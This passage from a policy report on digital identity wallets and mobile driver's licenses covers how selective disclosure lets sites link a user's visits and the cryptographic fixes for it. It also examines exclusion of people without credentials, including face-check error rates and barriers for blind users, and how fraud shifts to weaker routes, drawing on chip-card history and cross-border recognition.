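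The most revealing record may be on the user's phone. EU wallets must include a dashboard that shows users every relying party and what data it received. This helps them spot misuse, but an officer who unlocked the phone would find the whole history in one place, so wallets should let users delete entries. Illinois law protects people at a traffic stop by specifying that showing an officer a mobile driver's license is not consent to a search of the rest of the phone, but it doesn't protect them against a search warrant.

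### Why selective disclosure leaves a trail

Suppose Maria proves to an online wine shop that she is over 18, and later does the same on a website about addiction. Neither check reveals her name, but the two sites can still link her visits by matching the unchanged hashes, signature and phone key.

The wine shop also has her name and address, because it delivered the wine. Once the sites match their records, that one purchase under her own name is enough to identify her on all of them, including the addiction website.

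Unlinkability should also hold when a relying party works with the issuer. This is harder to achieve because the issuer created the signature and knows whose it is. The issuer could identify Maria if the addiction website handed over its logs, even if the phone never contacted the issuer.

### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to give Maria many copies of the credential, each with new salts, a new signature and a new device key. Her wallet uses each copy once, so the two websites receive no matching data. This works with current phones and data formats, and the EU's age-check app is designed to use it.

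Batches take more work to run. If each of California's 1.7 million active users made five presentations a day, the state would have to sign about 60 million copies a week, or roughly 100 per second. Signing hardware can handle that. A harder problem arises when a phone has been offline and runs out of copies, because the wallet must then either reuse one or refuse. The revocation list would also grow from 210 kilobytes to about 7.4 megabytes. The state could still recognize every copy, so batches don't protect Maria if a website shares its logs with the issuer.

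BBS signatures, named after the three cryptographers behind the original scheme, solve this problem with different mathematics. The issuer signs all the attributes together. For each presentation, the wallet combines the signature with fresh random numbers to produce a proof that it holds a valid signature on the attributes it shows. Maria can use one credential any number of times, because the proofs share nothing that would link them and even the issuer can't tell which credential a proof came from.

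The main obstacle to using some anonymous credentials is phone hardware. The EDPS explains that the protected chips in ordinary phones can store keys and make standard signatures but can't perform the calculations these credentials need. Without the chip, it is harder to stop someone from copying a credential to another device. New chips would take years to reach cheaper phones, so researchers are adapting BBS to work with existing chips. Anonymous credentials have existed for about 25 years but have seen little real-world use.

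Zero-knowledge proofs can be added to the mDLs that people already have. Instead of sending the signed list, Maria's wallet computes a proof that all of the following are true:

- A state on the verifier's list signed a credential.
- The credential contains "over 18: yes".
- The device key in the credential signed the random number for this request.
- The credential has not expired.

The website can check the proof but never sees the hashes, the signature or the key. The phone's chip makes the same signature as before, and the state doesn't have to change how it issues the credential.

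These proofs require more computation than an ordinary check, and verifiers need new software. They also make revocation difficult, because the wallet must show that a hidden credential is not on a list of revoked ones. The EDPS reports a proposal to give credentials very short expiry periods and have the wallet prove that the hidden expiry date has not passed.

Google published code for proofs of this kind in July 2025, and the European Commission has been testing them in its age-check app. ISRG, an internet security nonprofit, has developed a version for credentials already in use. Its partner, the SIROS Foundation, plans to build it into a European wallet called wwWallet. ISRG also sees a need for designs that can withstand quantum computers. A proof about an elliptic-curve signature is only as reliable as the signature itself, and if someone forged a signature, the proof would help hide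 which credential was false.

| Method | Can two relying parties link uses? | Can the issuer and a relying party together? | Main cost | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selective disclosure | Yes | Yes | None beyond the basic system | Standard in mDLs and EU wallets |
| Single-use batches | No, unless the wallet reuses a copy | Yes | Frequent reissuing and longer revocation lists | Part of the EU age-check design |
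| BBS signatures | No | No | New issuer software and limited support in phone chips | Mostly research and pilots |
| Zero-knowledge proofs on existing mDLs | No | No | More computation, new verifiers and unfinished standards | Early products and tests |

Even the best of these methods covers only the credential. A website can still recognize Maria by her internet address, a cookie or her account.

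### The dispute over the EU wallet

Under the EU's 2024 regulation, the wallet's technical framework must not let issuers of attributes "or any other party" obtain data for tracking or linking a user's transactions, unless the user explicitly authorizes it. Where a service doesn't need to identify the user, the framework must also enable techniques that ensure unlinkability. The cryptographer Lehmann calls these requirements strong privacy guarantees.

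The Commission then adopted the mDL standards for presenting data from the wallet. The EDPS notes that these standards support selective disclosure but not unlinkability. Cryptographers who reviewed the architecture in 2024 objected and recommended anonymous credentials such as BBS. Epicenter.works reviewed the same version and found severe shortcomings that it said contradicted the regulation's intent.

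The Commission has reportedly said it is waiting because current phones have limited support for the newer methods, the technology is immature, and standards are missing. It is following the research and may add zero-knowledge proofs later. The EDPS would prefer full protection from the start, even if that delayed the wallet. Failing that, it wants an architecture that makes it easy to add the new methods later.

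The Commission's first reason has become weaker, because proofs built on existing credentials work with the chips already in phones. The other two still hold to some extent. Governments could reduce the conflict by offering the wallet to banks now and holding back anonymous uses until the proofs are ready. Unlinkability matters a great deal when Maria proves her age or shows a ticket, but it makes little difference when she opens a bank account, since the bank must learn her name anyway.

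Few governments seem to be planning limits on surveillance. In September, Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reported that digital rights groups had warned that the safeguards were not ready and the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

### EU law and US state laws

The United States has no equivalent rule for all states. AAMVA's ban on server retrieval covers the most obvious form of issuer tracking, but it is an association guideline, not a statute. A 2025 Utah law goes further by restricting how the state monitors people's use of their digital identity, and an Illinois law addresses phone searches. Residents of other states may have neither protection in law.

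US state laws also tend to focus on what the government can see, while the EU rule covers "any other party", including websites that compare records and companies that supply wallets. EU residents therefore have much stronger legal protection against commercial tracking, but the practical difference is smaller for now because wallets in both places rely on the same linkable data format. EU residents can at least complain to a data protection authority that the law is not being followed.

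### When more sites ask for identity

A separate risk is that people will have to prove things about themselves far more often. A shop that would never have asked for a passport scan may ask for a credential if checking it costs almost nothing and takes two seconds. Cryptography can reduce what each request reveals, but it can't limit the number of requests.

Online age checks are the best evidence so far. In 2023 Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. The law listed the state's existing digital license among the accepted methods. More than 20 states have since passed similar laws, and the Supreme Court upheld the one in Texas in June 2025. The United Kingdom has required such checks since July 2025. *If the European Age Verification app launches today, it will be broken*, from the Dutch wallet project Yivi, calls the Commission's age-check app a stepping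 stone to the wider EU wallet.

This history doesn't prove that easy credentials cause the demand. Texas, Florida and North Carolina all passed age-check laws without having an mDL that TSA accepts. Adults in those states may have to upload a photo of a license or scan their face, and an mDL that reveals only that they are over 18 would be better for them than either. Louisiana's experience suggests only that a convenient credential makes such a law easier to write and harder to oppose as impractical.

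The net effect on privacy depends on how often people are checked and whether the checks can be linked. Suppose Maria used to show her full license online four times a year and now proves only her age, but does so 200 times a year. She reveals much less each time. If the 200 proofs are linkable, they form a partial record of her browsing, which the four license scans did not. If they are unlinkable, she probably has more privacy than before, although she can no longer visit those sites without a credential.

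The EFF argues that zero-knowledge proofs are not enough. An article quoted in Briefly's *Zero Knowledge Proofs Alone Are Not a Digital ID Solution* accepts that digital IDs may reduce identity fraud for businesses and governments, but says they leave the holder "vulnerable to the needs of the companies collecting such information". In *On the (Privacy) Harms of the European Digital Identity Framework*, Knabenhans, Veitch and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by modeling what information the EU system must reveal to work and tracing how that information could lead to harm. Privacy technology blocked some paths to harm, but better cryptography could not remove others because they followed from the system's basic function.

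Only rules about who may ask for data can deal with unnecessary requests. EU relying parties have to register what data they want, but Lohninger and Zimmermann point out that each country can decide whether to check that the request is proportionate. Austria has run such checks for years. They want Germany to do the same, at least for sensitive data, since EU wallets must support health records such as vaccination certificates by March 2029. The checks would slow down some honest businesses, but they would let a country refuse requests such as a shoe shop asking for customers' birth dates.

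### What fraud investigators lose

Unlinkability removes evidence that investigators could use. Suppose a bank discovers that a criminal enrolled as Maria. If his credential had a fixed signature, other companies could search their records for it and find everywhere he had used it. Unlinkable proofs leave them no shared signature to search for.

This loss is small for banks, because the criminal had to give Maria's name and license number to open each account, and investigators can search for those instead. The loss is much greater when nobody gives a name, as in age checks. An adult could set up a phone that answers age checks for thousands of teenagers, and each proof would look like it came from a different adult.

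The EDPS accepts that authorities fighting fraud may need to link transactions, but says they should identify the user only if the suspicion calls for further investigation. One way to do this is for the wallet to derive a different pseudonym for each website and each day. A site's operator who saw the same pseudonym 5,000 times before noon would know that something was wrong, but could not recognize an ordinary visitor the next day or match her to a visitor on another site. The method would miss someone who spread the same activity over hundreds of sites.

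A government should decide in advance which of these powers investigators will have. If it keeps a hidden way to reverse every pseudonym, a corrupt official or a hacker could also use it, and the critics' objection to dormant tracking applies again.

### Tests for a reviewer

Choong and colleagues recommend that a bank first set its privacy goals and map how data move through the system. The bank should then identify problems for customers, estimate how those problems would affect the bank, and choose controls. A reviewer of a government scheme can follow the same order, but should test the working system as well as read the documents.

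| Test | Result to look for |
|---|---|
| Record all network traffic during 100 presentations, including revocation checks | The issuer receives nothing about them, and the wallet provider receives no history |
| Search the software for server retrieval | The feature is absent, not just switched off |
| Prove "over 18" to two test websites and compare everything they received | Nothing matches that could single out the holder |
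| Repeat the comparison with the issuer's records | The issuer can't tell who visited |
| Keep the phone offline until it runs out of single-use copies | The wallet warns the user before it reuses one |
| Request more data than the website needs | The wallet blocks the request or clearly warns the user |
| Ask each party what it would hand over under a court order | A short list, with deletion dates |
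| Use one phone to answer age checks for many people | The scheme detects it without naming the holder |

How much each test matters depends on the use. A scheme that fails the comparison with the issuer's records could still be acceptable for opening bank accounts, where the customer gives her name and the law requires the bank to keep it. The same failure should rule the scheme out for age checks on sensitive websites, because the state could then find out which residents had visited them.

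## Keeping people without the credential from being shut out

Privacy safeguards only help people who have a digital credential. Anyone who can't get one depends on the other proofs of identity that banks and agencies still accept, and impostors can try to use those too. Before deciding which alternatives to keep, an agency needs to know who will rely on them and why.

### Who is left out, and at which step

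| Step | Who may get stuck |
|---|---|
| Having a document to build on | People with no current license, ID card or residence papers |
| Matching the issuer's records | People whose name, address or status is wrong in the records |
| Putting the credential on a phone | People with no smartphone or an old one, or no stable address for a mailed code |
| Passing a face check | People whom the software wrongly rejects, or who can't see to line up the camera |
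| Presenting the credential | People who can't read or follow the prompts |

Few adult citizens in the United States lack an identity document, but many have one that is out of date. The Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement's *Who Couldn't Verify Their Citizenship and Identity if the SAVE America Act*, based on surveys from 2023 and 2024, estimates that 2.6 million have no government photo ID. About 34.5 million, including people with no card, lack a driver's license or state ID that shows their current name and address. A mobile driver's license would copy the old details, so a bank that compared them with the application would see a mismatch.

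Rates of ID ownership differ by income and race. The Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement's *New CDCE Survey Shows Millions Lack ID as Voter ID Laws Spread* reports that 18 percent of Black citizens and 15 percent of Hispanic citizens have no driver's license. Among Black citizens under 30, 30 percent have none. Nondrivers can get a state ID card instead, but they first have to find their documents. About 21.3 million citizens have no proof of citizenship or couldn't get it by the next day.

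Needing a smartphone excludes more people than needing identity documents does. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026), 91 percent of US adults own a smartphone, so roughly 24 million don't. Ownership falls to 79 percent among people aged 65 and over and 80 percent in households with incomes under $30,000. These figures count any smartphone, so fewer people probably have one that can hold a mobile driver's license. Another 16 percent of adults have a smartphone but no home broadband, and some of them would struggle with a check that requires scanning a QR code on a laptop.

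In the EU, 52 percent of people aged 16 to 74 used an electronic identity in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Digital economy and society statistics* (2026). The share ranged from 99 percent in Denmark to 10 percent in Romania. Only some of the others were shut out. Eighteen percent of people said they had no electronic identity, 12 percent hadn't needed one, 7 percent didn't know it existed, and 4 percent were offline all year. The survey leaves out people over 74, so it probably understates how many people are shut out.

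Figures for migrants are scarce, and the American surveys cover only citizens. In Ireland, about 85 percent of non-nationals used an electronic identity for public services in 2025, compared with 92 percent of Irish nationals, according to Biometric Update's *Use of digital ID to access essential services jumps in Ireland*. These percentages appear to cover only people who already use an electronic identity, so they would leave out migrants who couldn't get one.

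### When the software rejects the right person

Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, measured how often remote checks reject honest people. Working with GSA, they had 3,991 people photograph an identity card and take a selfie on their own phones, once for each of five commercial products. The best product wrongly rejected 10.5 percent of them, the worst 53.1 percent, and the other three between 14 and 16 percent.

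One product rejected more than 21 percent of Black participants, compared with 15.8 percent of everyone who used it. The gap was larger than the researchers expected from chance. The product also rejected people with darker skin more often. Two of the five products treated all the groups about equally, so a buyer can avoid this problem by asking for results by demographic group.

A rejection could come from the photo, the document check, the face match or the liveness check, and the study doesn't separate them. Participants never learned whether they had passed, so they couldn't try again as a real applicant might. But the researchers left out people who gave up partway, who may have had the most trouble. The products date from 2023 and 2024. Some systems in the later DHS tests rejected far fewer genuine users, though DHS tested each step separately. Even at the best product's rate, an agency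 with a million honest applicants would need another way to identify about 105,000 of them.

### Blind and low-vision people

Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, studied how blind and low-vision people deal with identity checks for US government services, especially Social Security. They analyzed 219 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 people, 11 of them totally blind. (Parts of the paper give the number of interviews as 13.)

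Participants described failures at almost every stage. Some left the login page to fetch an emailed code, lost their session and had to start again with a new code. One lost access to a Social Security account because the system rejected every photo of an ID without explanation. Another took a friend to a Social Security office and had to say her Social Security number aloud, because she couldn't see the terminal's screen and its buttons had no raised markings.

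These workarounds also make fraud easier. Someone who can't complete a check alone may give a helper their password or let strangers overhear their Social Security number. Oommen and Sharma conclude that a check can be secure for sighted people but insecure for blind people, who end up using a riskier route.

They also argue that the barrier comes from liveness checks, which agencies add to stop deepfakes. These checks may require users to look at the screen to position their face, which someone who relies on a screen reader can't do alone. In their view, current designs put security against AI in direct tension with access for blind people.

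Most of the failures that the study's participants described involved photographing an ID, one-time codes, and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to block bots), all of which were in use before deepfakes became a concern. One participant found Apple's Face ID, which guides users with sound and vibration, much better than the face check at ID.me, a private identity company that Social Security uses. His experience suggests that agencies can make face checks accessible if they require guidance that doesn't depend on sight. The study's sample is too small to show how many blind people each kind of check excludes.

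A digital credential could spare blind users from photographing a card for each new service. One participant asked for nearly that, an identity verified once and stored on the phone. But if enrollment starts with a card photo and an unguided selfie, they would face the same barrier there. Scanning a QR code on a laptop would be another obstacle, so a check that runs entirely on the phone would probably work better for them.

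Several participants relied on phone calls as their most accessible option, and some worried that criminals could clone their voices. If an agency decides to close its phone line because of voice cloning, these users need a replacement first.

### What happened in Jharkhand

India offers the best-measured case of large-scale exclusion. Its national identity system, Aadhaar, links a number to a person's fingerprints and other biometrics. The state of Jharkhand began requiring people to authenticate with Aadhaar to receive subsidized food rations. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied these reforms using a large randomized experiment and natural experiments, which compare groups that a policy happened to affect differently. They found that corruption fell, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits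 at some point during the reforms.

Economists disagree about how much of the fall in corruption came from the fingerprint check. In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, critics of the study argue that its randomized part gives no evidence that the check reduced leakage, the loss of food before it reaches beneficiaries. If they are right, the check has clear drawbacks and no proven benefit of its own.

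The number of people removed from a benefit program doesn't show how many were ineligible. Tech Policy Press' *Aadhaar's success story deserves a closer look* reports that some economists think many of those who disappeared from India's welfare rolls were eligible people who failed fingerprint checks, rather than invented beneficiaries. The Wire's *Digital Exclusion* describes Sukra Oram, an 82-year-old who could no longer pass the biometric check after her hands changed with age. She died without getting her benefits back.

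Biometric checks can also improve welfare payments. According to Tech Policy Press, a randomized trial covering about 19 million people in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh found that biometric smartcards reduced delays and leakage. That program began before Aadhaar and used a separate database.

Jharkhand's figures can't be applied directly to European or American wallets. The state made the check a condition of receiving food, whereas a wallet holder can usually unlock the credential with a PIN and may, in principle, use something else instead. People could still lose benefits in the same way wherever a service requires the credential and offers no working alternative, so how much Jharkhand should concern European and American governments depends on whether people can really refuse a wallet.

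### Does "voluntary" hold?

The European Union's 2024 regulation makes using a digital identity wallet voluntary, at least on paper. It bans employers and services from disadvantaging people who don't use one, and requires wallets to be accessible to people with disabilities on an equal basis with others.

However, the regulation protects access through "other existing identification and authentication means" but sets no minimum standard for them. A bank could offer a branch two hours away as the alternative, and a court would have to decide whether that puts the customer at a disadvantage. The rule also only protects people who refuse the EU wallet, so the alternative could be another digital identity app. Nobody can tell yet how strictly authorities will enforce the rule, because most countries have no wallet.

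The United States has no general federal rule against shutting out people who lack a digital ID. Neither Utah's protection for people who use physical documents nor the stalled Stop Identity Fraud bill would stop a federal agency from eliminating the other ways to access its services.

Oommen and Sharma recount how the Social Security Administration came close to shutting out people without an online identity in early 2025. The agency announced that many people could no longer prove their identity by phone and would have to do so online or at an office. At the same time, it was cutting staff and closing offices. In 35 states, more than 10 percent of older people would have had to travel over 45 miles to the nearest office, according to a think tank they cite. The online identity was never compulsory, but it would have been the only option left for people who couldn't travel. After protests,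 the agency exempted applications for disability benefits, Supplemental Security Income and Medicare.

Success can have the same effect more slowly. Suppose an alternative costs $1 million a year to run, however many people use it, and 500 impostors try it each year. The numbers are illustrative:

| Honest people who use the alternative | Cost per honest person | Impostors as a share of users |
|---|---|---|
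| 50,000 | $20 | 1% |
| 10,000 | $100 | 5% |
| 2,000 | $500 | 20% |

As more people adopt the credential, the alternative looks more expensive and more suspicious, even though the number of impostors hasn't changed. A manager who sees only the last row will want to close the alternative, but the 2,000 honest people still using it probably have the fewest other choices. An agency should therefore decide in advance how long to keep the alternative and who will pay for it.

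### Alternatives compared

The costs and risks below are judgments, not measurements.

| Alternative | Whom it helps most | Cost | How an impostor could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office visit | People with no phone, or whom face software rejects | High: staff, premises and travel | Forged papers or a look-alike, but only one attempt per visit |
| Chip card and reader | People with a computer but no suitable phone | Medium: cards, readers and PIN resets | Stealing both the card and the PIN |
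| Helper with legal authority | People who can't manage the process alone | Low to medium: checking and recording the authority | Forged authority, or an abusive relative with real authority |
| Vouching | People with no papers or stable address | Low to medium: checking the person who vouches | Bribing or deceiving that person |
| Human review, including by video call | Blind people, people far from an office, and people whom software rejects | Medium to high: trained staff for each case | Live deepfakes and pressure on staff |

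Chip cards already work on a large scale. In the year to June 2026, 12.4 million people logged in with Italy's electronic identity card, according to the Italian Ministry of the Interior's *EIC in figures* (2026). The figure doesn't separate people who used a card reader from those who held the card against a phone, so it can't show how well the card serves people without smartphones.

A helper with legal authority should have a login in their own name. If a daughter uses her father's PIN, the bank can't tell whether she, her father or a thief is logging in. If she logs in as herself, the bank can limit what she does and end her access when he asks. Informal help is common. Eurostat found that 11 percent of people in the EU asked someone for help with an internet problem in 2025.

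NIST's current guidelines describe several roles for people who help applicants through identity checks. An "applicant reference" vouches for facts about the applicant, a "process assistant" helps with matters such as translation, and a "trusted referee" is trained to handle exceptions. Identity providers must have some way to handle exceptions, but NIST dropped an earlier requirement to offer trusted referees. A provider could therefore comply with a much weaker service, so an agency that wants referees should require them in the contract.

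Video calls with a trained agent are the most obvious remedy for the failures that blind participants described. One participant had used such a service at a private company and completed the check alone because the agent explained how to hold the document. But these calls also expose the agency to live deepfakes. To reduce that risk, the agent could guide the applicant while the applicant's phone or card reader reads the chip in a passport or identity card. For someone with no chipped document, the agent could arrange an office or home visit.

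### Making an alternative hard to abuse

An agency can't tell from a claim alone whether someone really has no phone, but if it rejects every such claim, it turns away the people who need an alternative to a digital credential. It therefore needs evidence that an honest person without a phone can provide and AI can't generate, such as a chipped card, an in-person visit or the word of someone whose identity it has checked.

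Any alternative to the digital credential should be easy to use once but hard to use repeatedly with stolen identities. An office visit might take a legitimate applicant an afternoon. A criminal with 1,000 stolen identities would have to send someone to an office 1,000 times, and staff or cameras might detect the same face returning. Home visits for people who can't travel preserve most of this protection. Vouching can also limit repeated fraud if each person may vouch for only a few applicants a year and loses that right if one proves fraudulent.

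Agencies can often avoid repeated identity checks. Oommen and Sharma's participants complained of having to prove their identity again at each login, call or visit. If Maria's mother has no smartphone, staff could give her a chip card or a physical security key during a single office visit. She could then use it at home with a suitable reader or computer, and the agency could stop accepting weaker evidence for her account.

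If the agency still doubts who someone is, it can limit what that person may do instead of refusing all service. It could let her apply for a benefit and start paying it, but delay a change of bank account for a few days and notify her at her old address. Someone with no address could name a shelter or caseworker to receive the notice. A delay is a poor choice for emergency food or medicine, where a mistaken refusal may do more harm than a small fraudulent payment.

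Some honest people will still fail identity checks, so they need a way to challenge the result. NIST's new guidelines call for formal redress, according to Biometric Update's *ATARC publishes implementation guide for NIST SP 800-63-4*. Redress is useful only if applicants learn, in a form they can read, which step failed, and if their case goes to a person who can overrule the software. If the cause is an error in the issuer's records, the issuer has to correct it and reissue the credential, or every bank and agency that checks the credential will receive the same error with a valid signature.

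## Uneven adoption across jurisdictions and how attackers use it

An impostor can avoid the credential check by claiming that he has no phone or that his state doesn't issue mobile driver's licenses (mDLs). He can then use an alternative that the bank keeps for such customers. Security engineers call this a downgrade attack because the attacker gets the other side to switch to an older, weaker method.

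### What each route is worth to an impostor

A criminal with several ways into a bank can compare what each is likely to earn him:

Expected gain per attempt = success rate × value of a success − cost of the attempt

Suppose a fraudulent account is worth $2,000 to him. These numbers, like those in the later worked examples, are illustrative.

| Route | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Expected gain |
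|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a card and a selfie | 10% | $20 | $180 |
| Call center | 5% | $30 | $70 |
| Wallet | 0.1% | $50 | −$48 |

The wallet is by far the hardest route, but adding it doesn't affect the criminal until the bank does something about the others:

| What the bank accepts | Best route for the criminal | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Photo or call | Photo | $180 |
| Photo, call or wallet | Photo | $180 |
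| Call or wallet | Call | $70 |
| Call with stricter questions (1% success) or wallet | None | −$10 at best |

Criminals don't calculate this precisely, and a gang that is good at phone fraud may keep phoning after another route becomes more profitable. The bank would still see little benefit from the wallet in its own figures until the third row.

AI can undo the last step by lowering the cost of each call. If a cloned voice and an automated caller cut that cost from $30 to $5, attacking the stricter call center becomes profitable again, earning the criminal an average of $15 per attempt. As attempts get cheaper, the bank has to further reduce either the success rate or what a success is worth. At a 1 percent success rate and a cost of $5 per call, the criminal loses money only if a fraudulent account brings him less than $500.

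### When closer checks on everyone else help

Supporters of wallets reasonably reply that as honest customers move to the wallet, fewer people send photos, so the bank can examine each photo more closely.

Suppose 100,000 applications a year pass a bank's automated checks, 500 of them from impostors. Staff can examine 5,000 applications by hand. Of the applicants they examine, they catch 80 percent of the impostors and wrongly reject 5 percent of the honest ones. The impostors all avoid the wallet, and staff choose at random which photo applications to examine.

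Share examined = 5,000 ÷ (honest applicants without a wallet + 500 impostors)

| Honest applicants who use the wallet | Photo applications | Share examined | Impostors caught | Honest photo applicants wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 5% | 20 | 0.25% |
| 50% | 50,250 | 10% | 40 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 10,450 | 48% | 191 | 2.4% |
| 95% | 5,475 | 91% | 365 | 4.6% |

Most of the benefit comes only at high adoption, because staff can't examine even half the photo applications until about 90 percent of honest applicants use the wallet. At the current American share, a little over 2 percent of the population, they would examine 5.1 percent of photo applications instead of 5 percent. A bank would do better than these figures if it picked out the most suspicious applications, but it can do that without a wallet.

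Staff wrongly reject roughly 230 to 250 honest people in every row. At first those people are spread across all applicants, but at 95 percent adoption they all come from the small group without a wallet, whose risk of wrongful rejection is about 18 times higher than before. This group also waits longer and probably includes many of the people for whom face checks and document scans already work badly.

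Closer checks can also send criminals elsewhere. Catching 365 of the 500 impostors would cut the photo route's success rate from 10 percent to 2.7 percent and its expected gain from $180 to $34. The call center would then be more profitable, with an expected gain of $70, so the bank has to tighten checks on both routes.

### What happened when bank cards got chips

Chip cards are a well-documented precedent for uneven adoption. A criminal can copy a magnetic stripe onto another card. A chip is much harder to copy because it uses a secret key to produce a new code for each purchase, much as a digital identity wallet signs a fresh random number. But countries adopted chips at different times, and a chip can't protect a purchase in which the buyer only types in a card number.

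Chip and PIN started in British shops on 1 January 2005 and became compulsory in equipped stores in February 2006, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud, says APACS*. APACS, the payments industry's association, said fraud losses on face-to-face purchases in Britain fell by two-thirds, from £218.8 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007.

Meanwhile, losses rose where the chip offered no protection. Phone, fax and online fraud cost £150.8 million in 2004, according to The Register's *UK card fraud hits £505m* (2005). By 2008, fraud without a physical card had reached £328.4 million, Electronic Payments International reported. Criminals also copied British card data onto magnetic-stripe cards for use in countries without chip and PIN. Finextra's *Card fraud abroad pushes UK losses up 25%* reports that losses abroad rose 77 percent in 2007 to £207.6 million, which was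 39 percent of all British card fraud.

Chips still seem to have helped overall. British card fraud losses grew more slowly than card spending between 2004 and 2008, so their share of spending fell from 0.14 percent to 0.12 percent.

The pattern was similar across the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), which covers the EU and some neighboring countries. According to the ECB's *Second report on card fraud* (2013), the share of shop terminals in the EU that could read chips rose from 65 percent at the end of 2007 to 94 percent at the end of 2011. From 2007 to 2011, losses from counterfeit cards at terminals and cash machines fell 34 percent, while losses from lost and stolen cards rose 9 percent. Digital identity wallets could lead to a similar rise in phone theft.

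The ECB reported that the share of counterfeit fraud committed outside SEPA rose from 61 percent in 2010 to 78 percent in 2011, and from 67 to 95 percent for counterfeit fraud at cash machines. These percentages exaggerate how much fraud moved abroad, because the foreign share also rises when fraud at home falls and fraud abroad stays the same. Total counterfeit losses fell, which suggests that criminals did not make up abroad for everything they had lost at home.

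The United States adopted chips later and faster. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, give the Federal Reserve's estimates from a survey of card networks:

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip payments as a share of in-person card spending | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| In-person card fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote card fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
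| Fraud per $10,000 of card spending | $13.55 | $13.46 |

A bank that looked only at shops would have seen fraud fall by a fifth in a year, even though the fraud rate for all card payments barely changed. The figures don't prove that the same criminals moved online. Remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion and in-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion, so even if all of that $0.77 billion had moved online, about a third of the increase would have had another cause, such as the growth of online shopping.

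Fraud also fell when banks and shops made the remaining routes harder to use. The ECB's 2013 report quotes the British card industry as saying that fraud without a physical card had fallen by a third since 2007. The industry credited better screening and 3-D Secure, which lets the card's issuer ask an online buyer for extra proof. The ECB (2021) found that counterfeit fraud outside SEPA fell because more countries had adopted chips, and that shop terminals and cash machines together accounted for only 20 percent of card fraud losses in 2019.

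The EBA found that card fraud in 2024 was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require strong authentication. Some of that difference may come from the kinds of purchases people make abroad. The EBA also found that, within Europe, newer frauds often target payments exempt from the requirement.

Identity fraud could shift faster than card fraud did. A criminal with a copied card needed a shop or cash machine that still accepted the magnetic stripe, sometimes in another country, whereas one with stolen personal data can apply to hundreds of banks without travelling. People will probably adopt wallet credentials more slowly than chip cards, because issuers mailed out chip cards, while most people have to request a wallet credential.

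### Gaps between jurisdictions

An impostor can choose whom to impersonate. Suppose a bank requires an mDL from Californians but accepts photos from residents of states that don't issue one. A criminal with stolen data on people across the country will impersonate residents of those states. Checking the address won't expose him, because the victim does live there.

| Applicant | Problem with using a digital credential | Stronger alternative to a photo |
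|---|---|---|
| Resident of a US state without mDLs, at a US bank | The applicant has no credential to present | Passport chip with a face check, or a branch visit |
| EU citizen whose country is late, at a bank in another member state | The bank may have to accept wallets before the applicant can get one | An existing national electronic identity or chip card |
| EU citizen with a wallet, at a US bank | The bank may lack the software and the issuer's key, and has no duty to accept the wallet | Passport chip with a face check |
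| American with an mDL, at an EU bank | The duty to accept EU wallets does not cover mDLs | Passport chip with a face check |

Some gaps exist within a single state. SC Media's *Identity proofing* counted 13 states plus Puerto Rico with mDLs that worked in Apple's wallet and 10 states with mDLs that worked in Google's, and the two lists didn't fully match. A resident of a participating state may therefore have a phone whose wallet doesn't support the state's mDL.

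Most EU member states are late with their wallets, so some gaps between countries could last beyond December 2027, when many private services must accept wallets. A bank that accepts a photo from people without wallets would give criminals a reason to impersonate citizens of the late countries.

American rules don't mention foreign credentials, but they don't exclude them either. The guidance from FinCEN and other regulators covers "government-issued" credentials and gives state mDLs as its example. A US bank could probably accept a Finnish wallet if the credential meets the conditions for an mDL and the bank has the technology to extract the data.

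For now, the passport covers more of these gaps than any wallet, though many people don't have one. Countries follow a common standard for passport chips and can use a directory run by the UN's civil aviation agency to exchange the keys for checking them.

### What mutual recognition requires

Suppose a Finnish woman moves to Boston and wants to open a bank account with her EU digital identity wallet. The data format may be the easiest part, since EU wallets and American mobile driver's licenses share some technical standards. The bank's software would still need to handle differences in how the two credentials record an address or an identity number.

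The bank also needs the Finnish issuer's public key and a reason to trust it. Anyone can create a pair of keys and sign a credential while claiming to be the Finnish government, so a valid signature means little unless the key is on a reliable list. AAMVA and the European Commission could exchange the lists they already keep, so that a bank wouldn't have to collect keys from 27 countries itself. They would also have to share news of withdrawn keys quickly, because a bank with last month's list might accept credentials from an issuer that has since lost control of its key.

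EU wallets also need a way to recognize legitimate American businesses. A Boston bank with no European office has no obvious place to register as a relying party, so an EU wallet might treat it like a fake lender. An agreement would need to give the bank a place to register or have the EU recognize an American register, which does not yet exist.

Matching assurance levels is harder than matching formats, because the two sides have to compare what issuers do in practice. Suppose 26 countries enroll one impostor in 10,000 attempts and a 27th enrolls one in 100. Criminals will concentrate on the 27th, as they would within the EU. A recognition agreement should therefore require independent tests of enrollment and let a bank stop accepting one issuer without rejecting the rest.

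The two governments would also have to agree on who is liable for mistakes. If the Finnish authorities enrolled an impostor and the Boston bank lent him $50,000, the bank would need to know whether it could recover the money, from whom, and in which country's courts. Without such an agreement, a cautious bank will keep asking for a passport even if its software can read the wallet.

### Where recognition stands

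The EU and the United States have compared their digital identity systems but not agreed to accept each other's credentials. Their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating policy, published a draft comparison in December 2023 and a final version the next spring. According to Biometric Update's *EU, US to continue aligning digital identity standards*, the comparison showed that the two sides' definitions and approaches to assurance had much in common. The largest difference was in trust services such as electronic signatures, which NIST's identity guidelines do not explicitly cover. The next phase was supposed to identify transatlantic uses for digital identity wallets.

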